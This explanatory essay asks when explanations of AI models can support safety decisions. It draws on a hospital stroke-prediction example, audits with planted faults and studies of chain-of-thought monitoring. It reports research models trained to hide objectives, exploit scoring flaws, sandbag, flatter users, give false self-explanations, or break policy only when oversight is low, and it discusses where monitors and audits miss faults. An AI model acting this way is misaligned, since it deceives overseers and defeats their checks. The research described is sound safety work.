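Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a model that predicts which stroke patients will die. An accurate explanation might show that predicted risk rises with age. The doctors would expect that, so it wouldn't affect their decision. If the explanation showed instead that predicted risk falls when a patient is unconscious, they would have to reject the model until someone fixed it.

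An explanation is relevant to safety if accepting it could change a decision about whether to train, deploy or rely on a system. This doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. People who believe a false explanation may release a dangerous model or withdraw a safe one. Researchers could also work out exactly how a language model chooses between "a" and "an" without learning anything about whether it would help someone build a weapon.

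Relevance also depends on the stakes. Suppose the hospital values the benefit of the model at 10 units and the harm from a serious hidden fault at 1,000. Using the model is then worthwhile only if the probability of such a fault is below 1 per cent. An explanation that lowers the hospital's estimate from 10 to 0.4 per cent would therefore change its decision, but one that lowers it only to 4 per cent would not. At a clinic where the benefit is the same but the fault would do only 200 units of harm, the threshold is 5 per cent, so lowering the estimate to 4 per cent would be enough.

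Markus and colleagues found that people often want explanations to check other properties of a model, such as fairness or robustness. They stress that explanations can't guarantee these properties. They think explanations are most likely to be worth the effort when errors have serious consequences or when a system has not yet been proven in practice.

### From an explanation to a decision

The argument for resting a safety decision on an explanation has five premises:

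1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. It covers the dangerous behaviour.
3. It holds for inputs that nobody has tested.
4. It holds even if the model or its provider has a reason to mislead.
5. Someone can act on it in time to prevent harm.

| Premise | Main objection | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| True of the model | Several mechanisms can pass the same tests | Swapped internal values, compact proofs |
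| Covers the danger | A good average can hide rare failures | Tests on the dangerous cases themselves |
| Holds for untested inputs | Conditions change, and a model may behave differently during a test | Data from new settings, proofs that cover every input |
| Survives a motive to mislead | The provider chooses the explanation, and a model can learn to give false ones | Examiners' own queries, audits with planted faults |
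| Someone can act on it | Real warnings get lost among false ones | Counts of false alarms, trials with the people who will use it |

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If each premise had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59 per cent.

### Average and worst-case fidelity

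Most measures of fidelity are averages over many cases. Suppose a model handles a million cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and an explanation is right about all the others but wrong about every dangerous one:

*average fidelity = 999,000 / 1,000,000 = 99.9 per cent*

*fidelity on dangerous cases = 0 / 1,000 = 0 per cent*

Random testing could easily miss rare dangerous cases. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. An evaluator would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and about three million if only one case in a million were dangerous.

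Worst-case fidelity is an explanation's lowest score in any group of cases that matters for the decision, and someone has to choose those groups. If every case counts as its own group, one mistake reduces the score to zero, and an explanation much simpler than the model will make at least one mistake if it has to predict every output. A narrower claim, such as "being unconscious never lowers the predicted risk", can meet this standard more easily. Compact proofs don't yet guarantee worst-case fidelity, because they guarantee only average accuracy. If a proof guarantees 95 per cent accuracy, all the dangerous inputs could be in the remaining 5 per cent.

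Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, give a realistic example. They trained models on records from a large stroke trial and planted a fault in some copies. One fault reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the prediction for only 1 per cent of the patients in the training data. An explanation of the original model would therefore still be exactly right about the faulty copy for the other 99 per cent. For the affected patients, the log-odds changed by an average of 3.85, or a factor of about 47 in the odds. If the original model put a patient's odds of death or dependency at 10 to 1, a change of that size would lower them to roughly 1 to 5.

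### Inputs that nobody has tested

Evaluators can choose groups only from the dangers they have thought of, and some dangers appear only in conditions that the tests leave out. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that violates a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. If every test runs with logging on, the explanation "it follows the policy" will predict every result correctly even though it is false.

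A mechanistic explanation might reveal such a rule without anyone having to trigger it, which is a large part of its appeal for safety. But researchers test these explanations on a limited set of inputs too, and nobody can yet prove that one holds for every input to a large language model.

Some people argue that extensive testing can partly make up for not understanding a system. Schuster and Boge reply that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and varied enough. A hospital can at least test the model on patients from other hospitals and later years. This covers changes the hospital can foresee, but not the possibility that the model follows a rule that depends on whether it is being observed.

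### Explanations from an interested provider

The person who supplies an explanation may want a particular decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a bug wants the explanation to be accurate. A bank that has turned down a loan applicant has a reason to prefer an explanation the applicant can't contest. A company that needs approval to release a model is in a similar position.

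The provider doesn't have to lie, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate this on standard data sets:

- *The method.* Four explanation methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model.
- *The counterfactual.* In a credit data set with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
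- *The model.* A linear model and a collection of decision trees agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.
- *The reference data.* In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the comparison group shifted almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

They also found that SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An examiner who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second classifier had learned nothing useful.

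Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. An examiner has to be able to run the model even to check whether an explanation relates to it, and with that access can also look for discrimination or other faults without the explanation.

This is a strong argument against relying on an explanation that the provider selected, but it doesn't rule out explanations that examiners produce themselves. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they consider it more important that the examiner designs them. A provider's explanation can also be useful if it makes a definite claim, such as "No applicant's postcode ever affects the decision". An examiner can try to refute that claim, and the provider can't easily reinterpret it afterwards.

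Examiners who can't query the model are in a much weaker position. *The Markup*, a news organisation, studied Amazon's product recommendations by training a stand-in model to imitate them. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the exercise with several stand-ins that predict about equally well. SHAP explanations of two of them contradicted each other, although both were random forests that differed only in their settings. The predictions don't show which explanation, if either, is true of Amazon's system.

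### Audits with planted faults

Researchers can test whether an audit would catch a hidden fault by planting one and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it find it. This tests the auditors and their tools together, and a missed fault is a failure however convincing the auditors' explanation is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and trained it to conceal this. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a later exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately performed below their ability.

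Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

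The auditor, another language model, could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

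Tools that examine the model's internal activations did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had gone through the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. For one behaviour in the easiest group, scepticism about AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but several other tools did better.

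Zhong and colleagues tested a possible weakness in such comparisons, which is that a tool may seem to reveal a model's workings when the model would have explained them if asked. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no using planted rules that depended on one to four of ten input fields. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation naming other fields, and some learned no explanation. An auditor saw a model's answers to ten inputs and had to predict its answers to others.

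| Extra information | True explanations: accuracy (%) | False explanations: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that scores how much each field contributes to the answer. Asking the models was the best tool when they told the truth. When they gave false explanations, relevance patching helped by about 4 points, and most other tools made almost no difference. The false explanations lowered accuracy by 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but they clearly led the auditor to name the wrong fields more often.

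These results suggest that an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's own account if the model may have learned to mislead, and that access to the model's internals helps only with a suitable tool. Although the rules were simple and the models had just 2 billion parameters, no method exceeded 61 per cent accuracy on models that had learned no explanation and followed rules with four fields.

### What a clean audit shows

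A detection rate from planted faults helps an auditor interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the hospital starts with a 10 per cent chance that its model has a serious fault, and the audit catches a fraction *d* of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a fault is

*0.1 × (1 − d) / [ 0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 ]*

With a detection rate of 58 per cent, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent, still well above the hospital's 1 per cent threshold.

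Liu and Yang had better results when they had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, audit 24 models with planted faults and eight without, three times each. It could query the models but not see inside them, and it found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models, or 96 per cent. At that rate, a clean audit would reduce the chance of a fault to 0.4 per cent. But the three runs on each model always agreed, so there were effectively only 24 independent tests, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a clean audit would leave a 2.2 per cent chance of a fault, which is too high for the hospital.

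The task was also easier than a real audit, because the prompt named the three kinds of fault that Liu and Yang had planted. The auditor missed only the smallest of the reversed effects, and a simple script written to look for these kinds of fault found all 24. The study therefore doesn't show how well the auditor would find unexpected kinds of fault.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a language model through brief extra training on that behaviour alone. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and recognisable part of the model's internal activity. Behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such trace. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. The detection rate in the formula is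 therefore probably too high for a real audit, although nobody knows by how much.

### Acting on an audit

An auditor can find the right evidence and still fail to act on it correctly. When Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent as it followed false leads.

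Liu and Yang's auditor also reported many problems, an average of 17.3 per run on models without a planted fault. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failures described real but small effects, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something they couldn't find in the model. When the auditor found a planted fault, it almost always listed that fault first. But it also put something first on the list in most runs on models without a planted fault.

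A doctor who received 17 warnings about a sound model would probably learn to ignore them. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it. Every report is a claim about the model's predictions, so the check doesn't require information about patients' outcomes. It removes reports of things the model doesn't do, but someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which of the remaining reports describe dangerous behavior.

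### Does a useful warning have to be accurate?

People in high-stakes fields often treat a language model's reasoning as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought present it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers in medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Such reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, so it is a poor basis for concluding that a system is safe. It may still help someone notice that the system is doing something wrong.

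*Monitorability* is how well a human or automated reader of a model's reasoning can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI did much to develop the concept. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning text can be useful evidence even if it doesn't accurately explain how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's tests include impossible programming tasks, in which the monitor has to detect that the model cheated. OpenAI compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything.

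*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) follows Guan and colleagues in distinguishing three things a monitor may look for: what influenced an answer, what steps or topics the model considered, and what properties the output has. A text can show one of these and not the others. For example, it might show that a model considered how to make a weapon, but not which sentence in the prompt led it there.

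*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score for detecting influences such as hints. It first calculates how much of the model's success is due to the hint:

*effect share = (success rate with the hint − success rate without it) / success rate with the hint*

*score = share of successful hinted runs that the monitor flags / effect share, up to a maximum of 1*

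Suppose the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the hint and 20 per cent without it. The effect share is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75, because a quarter of the successes would have happened without the hint. If the monitor flags 60 per cent of the successful hinted runs, the score is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. False alarms don't affect the score, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect 1. Anyone using the score to make a safety decision also needs the false alarm rate.

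The clearest evidence that inaccurate reasoning can still reveal what a model did comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Three models received mathematics problems they couldn't solve, each with a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer, while others required the model to solve a smaller puzzle first. A correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

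METR's researchers illustrate the difference between accuracy and monitorability with an invented example. A model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This explanation is inaccurate because it misstates where the calculation came from, but any reader can see that the model didn't solve the original problem.

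Among 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the text might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate language model was then given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and tried to detect whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It also caught about 99 per cent when the clue was so easy that the models didn't need to write anything about it.

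A monitor with these impressive rates could still be hard to use on rare behaviour. If 1,000 runs in a million were dangerous, it would catch 993 and raise about 38,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That might be acceptable if each alarm triggers a second automatic check, but not if each one needs an hour of an expert's time.

METR had good reasons for its setup, but the setup also limits what the results show about deployed models. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt that made them use the clues reliably, and this may have made them more likely to write about the clues. The results held up when METR made modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning, but training a model to hide it could have a different effect. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor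 than that of earlier models.

Some safety decisions therefore do not require fidelity. A monitor needs only a reliable sign of trouble to stop a run and investigate, and a false or incomplete text can provide one. Concluding that a run is safe because its reasoning looks harmless requires stronger evidence, which must show that dangerous behaviour of the relevant kind would have appeared in the text. METR's argument for expecting this covers only behaviour complex enough to need written reasoning. Repairing a model is more demanding still, because developers need to know what caused the fault, and a text that attributes the answer to a dream would lead them to look for the cause in the wrong place.

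### What safety cases and regulations require

Engineers in several industries justify relying on a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For the hospital's model, the main claim might be that doctors can safely use it to decide which patients to review first. One supporting claim would be that the model doesn't underestimate the risk to unconscious patients, and an explanation could be part of the evidence. Reviewers could then ask what supports each of the five premises. For example, they could ask whether the explanation covers rare patients and who chose it.

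The safety case format makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but it doesn't prescribe a test for explanations or a minimum level of fidelity, so the people who write the safety case have to justify both. The explanation also doesn't have to be the only evidence of safety. If a doctor reviews every patient within an hour whatever the model predicts, a fault in the model does less harm, and the hospital can accept weaker evidence about how the model works.

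US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The statute doesn't include a test for whether the stated basis is the one the software used. A doctor can check that basis against medical knowledge to learn whether the recommendation is justified, but this doesn't show how the software reached it. Markus and colleagues recommend combining explanations with other measures, such as reports on data quality and extensive validation on outside data.

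The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results. This covers more than fidelity, since a pilot can't use an accurate explanation that arrives too late. The definition doesn't specify how reliable the information has to be or how to measure that reliability.

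Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft with nearly the same wording and concluded that it required transparency about how a system works and arrives at its output, but arguably not an explanation in the computer science sense. Article 86 of the adopted Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is true of the model.

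This leaves room for the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe. A provider could choose a clear explanation from many defensible ones, and an examiner who rejected it would have no prescribed measure to cite. The flexibility is partly justified, because no single measure of fidelity suits every purpose, and a law that fixed one would invite companies to optimise for it. Regulators could instead require providers to state exactly what an explanation claims and give examiners enough access to test it.

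Reporting duties are starting to cover monitorability. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that researchers asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice such a report goes to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. Companies' figures will be comparable only if their monitors look for the same behaviour and raise false alarms at similar rates.
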